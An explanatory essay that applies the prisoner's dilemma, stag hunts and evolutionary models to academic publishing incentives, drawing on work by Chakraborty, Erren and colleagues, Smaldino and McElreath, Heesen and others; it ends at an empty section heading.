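# The prisoner's dilemma in academic publishing: whether honest researchers can keep cooperating when competitors cheat

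## The prisoner's dilemma and how researchers are graded

Universities and funding agencies decide whom to hire, promote and support largely on the basis of their publications. Two researchers who want the same post therefore compete over their publication lists, and one way to lengthen a list is to take less care over each paper. People who write about this problem often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation from game theory in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off when both act selfishly than when neither does.

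Chakraborty (2025) reduces the competition to a small table in *Academic publishing*, a post on the blog Leiden Madtrics. Researchers A and B each have limited time, which they can put into a few careful papers or many hasty ones. The numbers in the table are their academic rewards, with A's first and B's second.

| | B works carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A works carefully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
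| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both work carefully, each gets 3. Recognition comes slowly because good research takes time, but both build lasting reputations and their field gets results it can use. If A rushes while B is careful, A has the longer publication list at promotion time and gets 4, while B has a few good papers that hardly anyone has noticed yet and gets 1. If B rushes while A is careful, the scores are reversed. If both rush, neither gains an advantage, the journals fill up with papers that few people cite, and each gets 2.

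If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A gets one point more by rushing in both cases, so rushing is what game theorists call a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other player does. B's position is identical, so both rush and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Neither has to be greedy or suspicious for this to happen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, the argument requires only that each player knows his or her own payoffs.

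The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is the reward for cheating while a rival stays honest (4 here). R is the reward for mutual honesty (3), P is the "punishment" for mutual cheating (2), and S is the "sucker" payoff for staying honest while a rival cheats (1). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Mutual cheating is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing their choice alone. If A becomes honest and B does not, A drops from 2 to 1. Mutual honesty is not an equilibrium, because either researcher can move from 3 to 4 by defecting, the game theorist's word for making the selfish choice.

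Many writers also require that 2R exceed T + S, which matters when people play more than once. Suppose A and B agreed to take turns, with A rushing this year while B is careful, and B rushing next year while A is careful. In Chakraborty's table, each would get 4 + 1 = 5 over the two years, less than the 6 they would each get if both were always careful. If T were 6, taking turns would give each of them 7, and it would no longer be obvious that "cooperation" should mean both players being careful every time. Experimenters sometimes relax the condition on purpose. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* sets the two sides equal, so that a player who exploited a partner by mistake could make amends by accepting the same treatment in the next round.

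Chakraborty made these numbers up, as anyone drawing such a table must. The dominance argument depends only on their order, but that order is open to dispute. His 3 includes credibility, which comes late, and his 4 is mostly a quick promotion. A researcher who cares a lot about her standing in fifteen years, and who expects colleagues to know by then whose papers were good, might well put the 3 above the 4. The table shows what follows if researchers value the outcomes in this order.

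A real field has thousands of players rather than two, but the same logic applies if each researcher does better by rushing, no matter how many others are careful, and everyone does better when more people are careful. Group dilemmas differ, though, in how much harm one defector does. Someone who doesn't contribute to a public good, such as clean air, still benefits from it and leaves everyone else about as well off as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with drawing attention to a more harmful kind, in which a lone defector leaves the cooperators worse off than if everybody had defected. Competition for jobs looks like this second kind. If twenty people apply for one post, a single applicant with an inflated publication list can take it from nineteen honest ones. In the table, the honest researcher likewise gets 1 against a rusher, which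 is worse than the 2 she would get by rushing too.

### Where the game came from, and two relatives

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military, devised the game in January 1950 to test Nash's equilibrium idea. They had two people play it a hundred times for pennies. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, equilibrium play would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, and steady cooperation 50 cents and a dollar. The players actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium but well short of full cooperation.

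Albert Tucker, a mathematician, added the prisoners a few months later, when he had to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. He wrote a handout in May 1950 titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", a history that Rasmusen (2005) pieced together by asking Tucker himself. In the version told today, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other keeps quiet, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if both keep quiet, both get a token one. Each is better off confessing, whatever the other does. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print only in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

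John Nash, whose equilibrium Flood and Dresher were testing, was unimpressed by their experiment. He told them that a hundred rounds between the same two people are really one long game, because each player can react to what the other has already done. Theorists now call this a repeated game. A player who cheats in one round may lose the other's goodwill in all the rest. How strongly that threat deters cheating depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. It also depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, they have every reason to defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure future cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

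The stag hunt changes the payoffs instead. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both turn up for it, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag alone is worth 0. Here R is larger than T, so a hunter who is sure his partner will turn up does best to hunt stag. If he is sure his partner won't, he does best to hunt hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore Nash equilibria. If a hunter puts the chance of his partner turning up at *p*, the stag is worth 4*p* to him on average and the hare 3, so he should hunt stag only if *p* is above three-quarters. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate, however much he trusts the other player.

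So it matters a good deal which of these games researchers are playing, and that depends on what their employers and funders reward.

### Publish or perish

"Publish or perish" refers to grading researchers by how much and where they publish. According to *Academic Publication Drive, Games, and Consequences* (2025), recruitment, career advancement, job stability and recognition now depend on publications. Trueblood, Allison and colleagues (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, trace the problem to the two functions of a paper, spreading knowledge and establishing its author's credentials. A hasty paper that does little to spread knowledge can still establish credentials if the people evaluating a CV count papers without reading them.

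Evaluators can count a researcher's papers, the citations to them, and the standing of the journals they appear in. They often judge a journal's standing by its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that its recent articles receive. The best-known summary of a researcher's own citations is the *h*-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A researcher has an *h*-index of 10 if ten of her papers have at least ten citations each. *Inequality in measuring scholarly success* quotes Hirsch's suggested values for major research universities, about 12 for tenure and about 18 for a full professorship, "with large error bars". The index reflects quantity as well as influence, because someone with eleven papers cannot reach 12, however good the papers are.

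Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries, and weighted them by the number of researchers in each country. Ninety-two per cent used at least one quantitative measure of research, 61 per cent mentioned the number of publications, and 27 per cent mentioned citations. Most policies also covered teaching, funding and mentoring, and 77 per cent included some qualitative judgement of research.

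*Global South professorial promotions 'rely too much on metrics'*, a Times Higher Education news report on the same study, puts the share of institutions whose policies mention publication numbers at 86 per cent in the Global South and 40 per cent in the Global North. A few very large research systems may account for much of this gap, since the regional differences in Lim and colleagues' statistical models lose significance when they leave out the ten biggest countries. Chakraborty mentions that Iran requires students to publish to graduate and that Turkish universities pay for publications. Replying to a reader under the Leiden Madtrics post, he describes an Indian points system for college recruitment in which two papers in bottom-quarter journals earn more than one paper in a top-quarter journal. For an applicant under that rule, the 4 and the 1 in his table are almost literal.

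Lim and colleagues recorded whether a criterion appears in a document, not how much weight a committee gives it, and they gathered the documents through a network of contacts rather than a random sample. A committee may count papers without a written rule to do so, or ignore a rule it has. But researchers choose how to work according to what they think will be rewarded. A young scientist who believes that the longest publication list wins will make decisions as if she were in Chakraborty's game, even if her committee would have preferred three good papers.

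Bornmann and Osório (2026) defend the use of publication counts and journal prestige in *The scientific game*. They describe these measures as a currency that motivates enormous effort from researchers, whom nobody pays per discovery. They accept that it also rewards gaming under extreme competition, but they would rather repair it than abolish it.

### What counts as cheating

The most serious form of cheating is fraud, which means making up data, falsifying data, or plagiarizing. Questionable research practices fall short of fraud but make results look better than they are. *The credibility crisis in research* calls some of these "lying by omission", as when a scientist leaves out details of a study's design that would worry a reader, and separates them from conscious fraud such as reporting analyses that nobody ran. A common example of a questionable practice is *p*-hacking, or trying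 one analysis after another until something comes out statistically significant. Other practices don't involve the data, such as adding needless citations or listing co-authors who contributed little. The mildest cases break no rule, such as publishing a hasty study or splitting a single project into four thin articles, which academics call salami slicing.

Writers who invoke the prisoner's dilemma place defection at different points on this scale, and some use it for conduct that is not on the scale. Chakraborty means hasty, low-quality work. In *A tragedy of the (academic) commons*, which is about social psychology, defecting is only declining to spend time repeating other people's experiments. Bornmann and Osório apply the dilemma to researchers who hoard data because they fear that a rival will publish first, or who let their collaborators do the work. Casadevall and Fang (2023), in *Prisoner's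 science*, apply it to establishing who made a discovery first, sharing laboratory materials, and choosing a journal in biomedicine, and conclude that cooperation is the best strategy for scientists as well as for science. If cooperating were best for each scientist in a single encounter, there would be no dilemma, so their conclusion makes most sense where scientists expect to deal with each other again.

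The kind of cheating affects the mathematics, because only some kinds can end a career. If a cheat is exposed with probability *q* and then gets nothing, while honest researchers' rewards stay the same, the temptation payoff in the table falls from 4 to 4(1 − *q*), and the payoff for mutual cheating falls from 2 to 2(1 − *q*). When *q* is below a quarter, cheating still dominates. Between a quarter and a half, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which honesty is best against an honest rival and cheating is best against a cheat. At *q* = 1/3, a researcher does better by staying honest only if she thinks her rival is more likely than not to be honest too. Above a half, honesty is best whatever the rival does.

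For salami slicing, *q* is close to zero because there is no offence to expose. For invented data, *q* could take any value, and the penalty could be far worse than getting nothing. An argument that works for hasty papers may therefore fail for fraud, and we can learn little about how many researchers rush from evidence that fraud is rare. The calculations also leave out rivals who do not care about exposure or about the field. Whether honest researchers can hold out against competitors who cheat depends on the payoffs and probabilities in real careers, and on who the competitors are.

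## The view that honest researchers are trapped

On the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma, an honest researcher has no good move. If she takes time to finish her work, she loses out to someone who doesn't, and if she hurries, she helps make her field worse. Erren, Shaw and Morfeld (2016) made this argument carefully in *Analyzing the Publish-or-Perish Paradigm with Game Theory*. They began with statements about who ought to get more than whom and worked out which game follows, whereas Chakraborty simply wrote numbers into a table.

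### Publishing early or late

They imagine two researchers working towards related discoveries, at the same career stage and with similar grants and publication records. Each can publish early or late. The early publisher releases an incomplete paper with minor errors or confusing terminology, then fixes these in a second paper. The late publisher waits until the work is finished and publishes one sound paper. Both eventually publish the same science.

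The two researchers are in the same position, so four letters cover all the payoffs. The table shows one researcher's payoffs, with numbers that fit the two scenarios Erren and colleagues consider.

| Outcome for researcher A | Payoff | Strong scenario | Weak scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publishes early, B late | *b* | 4 | 4 |
| Both publish early | *a* | 3 | 2 |
| Both publish late | *d* | 2 | 3 |
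| A publishes late, B early | *c* | 1 | 1 |

They regard part of the ordering as evident. A researcher does best by publishing early while the rival waits (*b*) and worst by waiting while the rival publishes early (*c*). The payoffs when both publish early (*a*) and when both wait (*d*) fall in between. They justify this on the grounds that the science is the same either way.

That leaves open whether two early publishers do better or worse than two late ones. In what they call the strong publish-or-perish scenario, the early pair does better, so *b* > *a* > *d* > *c*. This ranking is plausible where committees count papers, because each early publisher ends up with two papers and each late publisher with one. If B publishes early, A gets 3 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. If B waits, A gets 4 by publishing early and 2 by waiting. So both publish early and get 3 each, more than the 2 each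 would get if both waited.

Rushing is the dominant strategy here, but this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both researchers would rather both rush than both wait. They would vote against any rule that made everybody wait, though their readers may be worse off because they must work through a flawed paper and then its correction.

The weak scenario gives finished work more credit, so two late publishers do better than two early ones. The order becomes *b* > *d* > *a* > *c*, which is a prisoner's dilemma with *b*, *d*, *a* and *c* as T, R, P and S. The payoffs now match Chakraborty's table. Publishing early earns A one point more whatever B does, so both still rush and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 if both had waited. Erren and colleagues also rule out gains from taking turns.

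So evaluators can reward complete work more than incomplete work and still get incomplete work. A's decision depends only on whether *b* is greater than *d* and whether *a* is greater than *c*, and neither answer changes between the scenarios. Raising *d* from 2 to 3 makes the researchers regret the outcome but gives neither of them a reason to behave differently.

Erren and colleagues don't break their payoffs into parts, but doing so shows how much the reward for finished work would have to rise to remove the incentive to publish early. Let *V* be the credit for being first, which the two researchers split equally if they publish at the same time. Let *k* be the extra credit for a complete paper, and *m* the extra credit for having two papers on a CV instead of one. Then *b* = *V* + *m*, *a* = *V*/2 + *m*, *d* = *V*/2 + *k* and *c* = *k*. Publishing early is best, whatever the rival does,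 as long as *k* − *m* is less than *V*/2, so *k* would have to rise to at least *V*/2 + *m*. Setting *V* = 4, *k* = 1 and *m* = 0 gives the payoffs in the weak scenario, and *V* = 2, *k* = 1 and *m* = 2 gives those in the strong scenario.

If a committee stops counting papers, *m* falls to zero. The researchers then leave the strong scenario, but they remain in the weak one unless the credit for completeness exceeds half the credit for being first. On this breakdown, counting papers makes the problem worse, but the race for priority is enough to cause it. Erren and colleagues' remedy also targets priority. They propose that researchers deposit a sealed account of a finding so that they can later prove they had it first.

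They also consider researchers who care less about their own credit than about falling behind a rival. In the weak scenario, if A publishes early, A's payoff is 3 higher than B's when B waits and equal to B's when B also publishes early. If A waits, A's payoff is at best equal to B's and at worst 3 lower. Publishing early therefore guarantees that A never falls behind. This holds whenever *b* > *c*, so it also applies in the strong scenario, and increasing the reward for two finished papers would not change it.

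This seems a fair description of two people who will apply for the same post, but strictly speaking it removes the dilemma again. If A and B care only about their lead over each other, they tie whether they both publish early or both publish late, so they lose nothing by rushing. The rush harms anyone who has to rely on their first papers.

### Authorship and impact factors

Shaw had already applied the prisoner's dilemma to two other parts of academic life in *The Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2014), an article in EMBO Reports. One involves honest people who try to follow the rules on authorship, and the other involves universities that use journal impact factors.

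Authorship rules forbid guest authors, who are listed on papers they did not contribute to, and ghost authors, who contribute but are not listed. Shaw and Erren (2015) write in *Ten Simple Rules for Protecting Research Integrity* that researchers who suspect a paper names the wrong authors have a duty to say so, but may lose their job or even their career for doing it. Junior researchers often have no clear way to raise a concern. Even when they do, the university's integrity officer may have too little power to stop the junior researcher from suffering for the complaint or to hold the senior one to account.

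Suppose a head of department expects two junior researchers to put his name on their papers. If both refuse, he will find it awkward to punish them both, and they keep the credit for their work. If only one refuses, she gets a reputation for being difficult, and the other gets his support for the next job. If both give in, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both share credit with someone who did nothing. Each may well do better by giving in whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The head of department sets the payoffs, roughly as the prosecutor does in Tucker's story. If he stopped asking, the dilemma would disappear without either junior having to trust the other.

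Giving in does longer-term harm. Shaw and Erren point out that juniors who accept guest authors under pressure are more likely to come to see the practice as acceptable. Social Science Space (2026) warns that even small differences in recognition for authorship can accumulate over a career until they affect who stays in academia.

Many researchers have encountered guest authorship, also called honorary authorship. In *Understanding of Authorship Guidelines and the Frequency of Authorship Misuse*, a 2025 survey at Qatar's largest healthcare provider, 70.5 per cent of respondents had encountered it, and 45.5 per cent had encountered ghost authorship. In an earlier survey with the same questionnaire, the figures were 74 and 34 per cent. A systematic review found a much lower pooled figure for honorary authorship, 26 per cent, in settings without clear guidelines.

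These surveys count people who have met the practice even once in a long career, so they don't give the share of papers with a guest author. They also don't show that the people involved knew better and felt unable to object. In the Qatar survey, 24 per cent had never heard of the main international guidelines on authorship in medicine, and the rest had heard of them but weren't familiar with the content. Someone who adds the boss's name because she thinks authorship works that way needs the rules explained to her, but she isn't in a dilemma.

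Some guest authorship is also a bargain between willing partners. Two researchers who each write three papers a year and add each other's names can each list six. This cooperation disadvantages colleagues who list only their own three.

The impact factor puts universities in the position of the players. Shaw and Erren object that committees which misuse it hire people and fund projects on an irrelevant measure, and so may employ the wrong researchers to study the wrong questions. A university might agree and still be afraid to be the only one to stop. Its staff would feel free to publish in less prestigious journals, while outside funders and ranking agencies might keep rewarding prestige. A university that kept using impact factors after its rivals had stopped might win the grants they lost. If so, each university does better by continuing, even though all would do better if all stopped.

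Since Shaw wrote, many institutions have at least promised to stop together. The Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks institutions not to judge researchers by journal impact factors. According to RealClearInvestigations' *To Combat Academic Fraud, Scholars Confront Hallowed Tradition* (2026), 3,500 organisations and 23,000 individuals have signed it since 2012. Since 2022, some 700 organisations and 450 higher education institutions, including 27 per cent of Europe's PhD-awarding universities, have made commitments to a similar European body, the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment.

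These numbers are only weak evidence against Shaw. Universities in a strict prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to give anything up, but signing requires them to give up very little. A signatory can go on hiring as before and is just as tempted to. Chakraborty, replying to a reader on Leiden Madtrics, concedes that much of this remains aspirational until hiring and promotion change. A university that had dropped impact factors from its hiring decisions, and had kept them out after losing a few candidates or grants, would be much better evidence that universities can escape the dilemma.

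### Objections and replies

Erren, Shaw and Morfeld assumed their payoffs. They didn't ask researchers what they would give up to be first, or follow the careers of people who waited. They could reply that they need only the order of the payoffs, and that they got the same behaviour in the weak scenario, where they changed the order in favour of late publication. This partly answers the objection, but they kept *b* > *d*, the comparison a patient researcher would dispute.

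They think *b* > *d* is evident because both routes lead to the same published science, with only minor errors along the way. If the early paper contains a serious mistake, its author may end up with less credit than if she had waited. But this will change her behaviour only if somebody finds the mistake before the hiring committee meets. On a three-year contract, the mistake may be found too late, so the assumption is more convincing for people with short contracts than for people with permanent posts.

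The game also assumes that the two players are equals, which real rivals often aren't. A professor with a permanent post may care little about being first. If half of *V* is worth less to her than the credit for a complete paper, she should wait whatever anyone else does, while a postdoctoral researcher on the same problem should rush. Peter Higgs, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics, had an *h*-index of 10 when Erren and colleagues looked it up, less than the 12 or so that Hirsch suggested for tenure. He could have a distinguished career on few papers partly because he got his post decades before anyone calculated an *h*-index. Erren and colleagues could reply that this supports their argument, since a young Higgs would now be competing with people who publish more.

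Adding more players strengthens their case. A researcher who values mutual patience most, so that *d* is 4 and *b* is 3, with *a* still 2 and *c* still 1, is in a stag hunt. She should wait if she thinks the chance that nobody else will publish early is more than a half. With one rival who is 90 per cent likely to wait, she should wait. With ten such rivals, acting independently, the chance that all of them wait is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, and she should rush. Researchers in that field could all prefer mutual patience and be 90 per cent reliable, and still end up publishing early.

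Erren and colleagues model researchers who play the game only once. People who will meet again can punish a rival who publishes prematurely, as Nash pointed out about the first prisoner's dilemma experiment. But a particular discovery happens only once, and whoever loses the race may have left the profession before the next one. Repeated play can also support the wrong kind of cooperation. *Incentives for Researchers* (Dietrich, 2018), a bachelor's thesis on game-theoretic models of misconduct, describes a model by the economists Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia in which scientists decide how much effort to put into their work and whether to check each other's. When they play repeatedly, they can settle into an arrangement in which nobody makes an effort and nobody checks.

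A more damaging objection is that publishing early isn't dishonest. A researcher who publishes preliminary results, labels them as such and corrects them in the next paper has deceived no one, and colleagues may be glad to have the results sooner. The temptation to invent data could also be much stronger than the temptation to publish early. In a model by Lacetera and Zirulia that Dietrich builds on, a scientist can commit fraud only after a project has failed, so the honest alternative is to have no result at all, whereas the patient researcher in Erren's game is sure of a good paper eventually.

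The fraud model also includes a reader, who decides whether the paper is worth checking. If scientists never cheated, readers would have no reason to check, and if readers never checked, scientists would gain by cheating. Lacetera and Zirulia find that some fraud occurs in every equilibrium, but they do not predict that everybody defects.

Gall and Maniadis's 2018 model, which Dietrich also describes, leaves out the reader. Competing researchers choose between honest work, mild questionable practices and severe ones. Depending on the costs and rewards, the game has four possible equilibria, including one where everybody is honest. Gall and Maniadis also find that a higher reward for publication leads to more severe practices but fewer mild ones, and to less misconduct overall. From the race to publish alone, one would expect more of both.

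Erren, Shaw and Morfeld could answer that "early" can stand for any shortcut. If a shortcut leaves a researcher better off even after allowing for the likely punishment, whether or not the rival takes it too, the same argument applies. This is probably true of guest authorship, since Shaw and Erren complain that universities rarely detect or punish it. For invented data, it depends on how often cheats are caught and what happens to them.

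## The view that poor methods spread without anyone deciding to cheat

In Erren, Shaw and Morfeld's account, researchers knowingly publish too soon. Research can also get worse without anyone making that calculation. Suppose some laboratories use small samples and loose statistics because their members sincerely believe that this is how research works. These labs publish more than their careful neighbours, so they win more grants and train more students, who keep the same habits when they start their own labs.

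Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that poor research methods spread by natural selection in the ordinary sense. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that the variation affects survival or reproduction, and that offspring inherit it. Research methods meet all three conditions, so a field's methods can deteriorate without any scientist deciding to cut corners.

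Smaldino and McElreath's main evidence concerns statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Methodologists have been telling psychologists to increase it since 1962. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four, and power showed no sign of improving over the period. This is good evidence that urging researchers to increase power has failed, but weaker evidence of selection for poor methods, which should have reduced power over time unless it was already as low as it could go by 1960.

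### A population of honest labs

Because the data could not settle the matter, Smaldino and McElreath simulated a population of 100 labs, none of which ever cheats. Each lab has a power, *W*, which is its probability of recognising a true hypothesis as true. Here the word covers everything a lab does to reach a conclusion, including its statistical tests. Each lab also has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. Together they determine the false-positive rate, the probability that the lab will mistake a false hypothesis for a true one:

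false-positive rate = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

A lab can achieve perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but then its false-positive rate is also 1. With more effort, it can keep its power high and produce fewer false positives. The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.8/16, or 0.05.

Effort takes time, so in each round a lab with effort *e* starts a new project with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. A lab with the minimum effort always starts one, and a lab with an effort of 75 does so 62.5 per cent of the time. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result and reject every negative one. The table applies these rules to three labs with a power of 0.8.

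| Effort | False-positive rate | Projects per 100 rounds | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.20 | 76.5 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 100 | 68 | 88% |

The lab with an effort of 15 publishes two and a half times as many papers as the lab with an effort of 75, but it starts only 22 per cent more projects. Most of its advantage comes from being wrong more often, because it can publish false positives but not correct negative results. If journals accepted every result, it would publish only 22 per cent more papers. Selection for low effort would then be weaker but would continue. Smaldino and McElreath think their conclusion holds as long as either negative results are harder to publish or low effort increases output.

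After each round, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten more and copies the one with the highest accumulated payoff, which at this stage depends only on publications. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change. No lab revises its own methods.

When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power evolve, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so labs found support for every hypothesis they tested. They consider this case unrealistic because reviewers can check some aspects of power, such as sample size. When they held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature.

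The simulations ran for a million rounds and a lab lives for about a hundred, so each run covers about ten thousand lab lifetimes. Modern science has existed for only a handful of them. The model therefore shows the direction of selection but gives little idea of its speed. Poor methods would spread faster if researchers deliberately imitated successful rivals.

### Replication and penalties

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, having labs repeat each other's experiments slowed the fall in effort but did not stop it reaching the minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. This happened under conditions very favourable to replication. Journals published every replication, which was worth half as much as a new finding. A lab gained a further 10 per cent of a paper's original value when another lab confirmed the result, and lost 100 times the original value when another lab failed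 to confirm it.

To find out why, they ran a simpler version in which half the labs had high effort, half had low effort, and nothing evolved. With enough replication, the careful labs did better on average. But in the full model, the lab that reproduces is the most successful of ten, so a penalty can make careless labs do worse on average and still leave one of them at the top. Some careless labs are lucky enough that nobody catches their mistakes, and they outpublish every careful lab. If each careless lab has a one-in-five chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of ten careless labs escapes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

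*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015), from which the later model was developed, had already shown that whatever makes an original finding unreliable also makes replications of it unreliable.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports that Florian Kohrt rebuilt the model in another programming language without consulting the original code. Most of the results matched, but one differed because the original program always used the starting value of 1 per cent instead of each lab's own inclination to replicate. In the corrected version, labs drifted towards replication until, after about 730,000 rounds, they did almost nothing else. Their replications were careless, and journals accepted them whatever the result. Effort eventually fell so far that careless new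 findings were better rewarded, and the labs went back to producing those. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, and their conclusion about effort stands.

### How this differs from a prisoner's dilemma

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a lab gains from lower effort whatever other labs do, just as a researcher gains from rushing in Chakraborty's table. But nobody has to notice this advantage, because each lab does what its founder learned as a student rather than comparing payoffs and choosing, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would.

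Two common responses to the dilemma, appeals to conscience and retaliation, therefore don't work. Researchers who already believe they are doing good work see no reason to change, and a lab that stays careful on principle just leaves fewer successors. Under tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, a careful lab would respond to a careless one by becoming careless itself. Selection favours that change anyway, and the careless lab wouldn't know what it had done to provoke it.

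Smaldino and McElreath also argue that reciprocity and punishment can sustain cooperation when cooperators get something back that helps them survive. Careful research gives everyone better knowledge, but that knowledge does not get a lab's students hired. They concede that rigorous scientists might form coalitions that publish more than careless individuals do. They also say that real researchers are probably a mixture, with some responding to incentives and others passing on bad habits in good faith.

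Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, models competitors who inherit their practices but choose how hard to work. They care about doing the job well as well as about surviving. Society ranks them by a proxy, such as a publication count, that only partly reflects what it wants from them. Practices drift towards the proxy but stop at a fairly stable level, which depends on how well the proxy reflects the real goal and how strongly people care about that goal. Conscience affects the outcome because these competitors choose their effort, which the labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model do not.

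Conscience can also influence those who hire researchers. A hiring committee that reads candidates' papers instead of just counting them changes which labs have successors, and Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many committees try to read them.

### A researcher with no rivals

Researchers can publish too soon even without competition. The philosopher Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, considers a single scientist who cares only about credit and has no competitors. She decides how sure she wants to be that a result will hold up before she publishes it. The higher she sets this probability, *p*, the fewer studies she finishes in a year.

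Heesen assumes that each further gain in reliability requires giving up more speed than the last, and that certainty can't be reached. He also assumes that reviewers accept some erroneous papers, and that accurate results earn credit in proportion to their value to society while erroneous ones earn more than their value warrants. He proves from this that the level of reliability *p* that maximises a scientist's credit is lower than the level that would be best for society, except in some special cases where the two are equal.

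In one of Heesen's examples of how speed might depend on reliability, a scientist whose papers have reliability *p* works at speed 1 − *p*². Suppose reviewers accept every accurate paper and half of the erroneous ones, and that a published error earns her as much credit as a published truth. Her credit per year is then proportional to (1 − *p*²)(*p* + ½(1 − *p*)), which is highest when *p* is one-third. If published errors are worth nothing to society, the value of her work is proportional to (1 − *p*²)*p*, which is highest when *p* is about 0.58. If an error does as much harm as an accurate result does good, the best *p* for society rises to about 0.70, but she still maximizes her credit at one-third. Even the best *p* for society is well below 1, because a scientist who accepted no risk of error would never publish.

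What is best for the scientist differs from what is best for society only because reviewers miss some errors. The assumption that errors earn too much credit is plausible, since scientists go on citing findings that have been refuted or even retracted. It would be false if colleagues punished honest mistakes more harshly than the damage warranted, which would make the scientist too cautious. Heesen (2025), in *Expediting the Flow of Knowledge Versus Rushing into Print*, uses the same argument to discuss Fleischmann and Pons, whose claim to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature did not hold up when others tried to reproduce it.

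Heesen's scientist does make a choice, so his argument doesn't depend on selection, though he expects selection to favour people who choose as she does. Trusting her colleagues wouldn't help her, because her calculation doesn't include what they do.

*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) also models one researcher, who divides her resources between new questions and checks on earlier findings, and chooses the size of each exploratory study. In the basic case, she has resources for 2,000 observations, and setting up each study uses the equivalent of 20. One in five new hypotheses is true, the real effects are modest (a correlation of 0.21), and journals publish a new finding only if it is statistically significant.

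Suppose a researcher devotes all her resources to new questions. On a standard test, a study with 22 observations has a power of about 15 per cent, and one with 176 has 80 per cent. She can run about 48 of the small studies or 10 of the large ones. After allowing for journals' slight preference for larger samples, she would publish about 2.9 papers from the small studies, of which 1.2 are correct, or 2.0 from the large ones, of which 1.6 are correct. Small studies therefore help her CV but make the published literature less reliable.

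In Higginson and Munafò's model, across the values they took from the literature, the best career strategy was to spend most of one's effort on new questions and run studies with 10 to 40 per cent power. About half the findings published under this strategy were wrong. The problem was worse when evaluators gave extra weight to novelty and considered only a researcher's few best papers, as the British national assessment did when it asked for four. In this model, science would benefit more if evaluators gave additional papers, including checks on earlier work, more weight, even though judging people on fewer papers might seem to relieve the pressure to publish.

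### Careful, careless and dishonest researchers

Neither the labs in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation nor the lone researchers commit fraud. *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* (Grimes, Bauch and Ioannidis, 2018) includes some researchers who do. It divides a field into diligent researchers (65 per cent), careless ones (33 per cent) and unethical ones (2 per cent). In each funding cycle, every group receives money in proportion to what it published in the previous cycle. Diligent researchers submit 5 per cent of their false positives for publication and careless ones 10 per cent. Unethical researchers are as thorough as the diligent ones, but they also submit some manipulated or dubious results.

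The diligent group loses ground, and does so faster in fields where more positive results are false. If a quarter of the positive results researchers find are false, careless researchers submit only about 1 per cent more positive results than diligent ones, and unethical researchers about 18 per cent more. If four-fifths are false, the figures are about 17 and 60 per cent, because diligent researchers have far more false results to discard.

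Catching fraud has limited benefits. Using their standard figures, Grimes and colleagues calculate that the unethical group's funding shrinks only if more than 77 per cent of its dubious publications are caught, and the careless group then gains much of the money. Rewarding diligence heavily helps more, but the trustworthiness of published work still declines slowly unless fraud is also penalised.

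The 77 per cent threshold is probably too high for real life. In the model, detection works only by taking money away, because nobody moves from one group to another. A real researcher considering fraud might be put off by a much smaller risk of detection.

### When careful methods win

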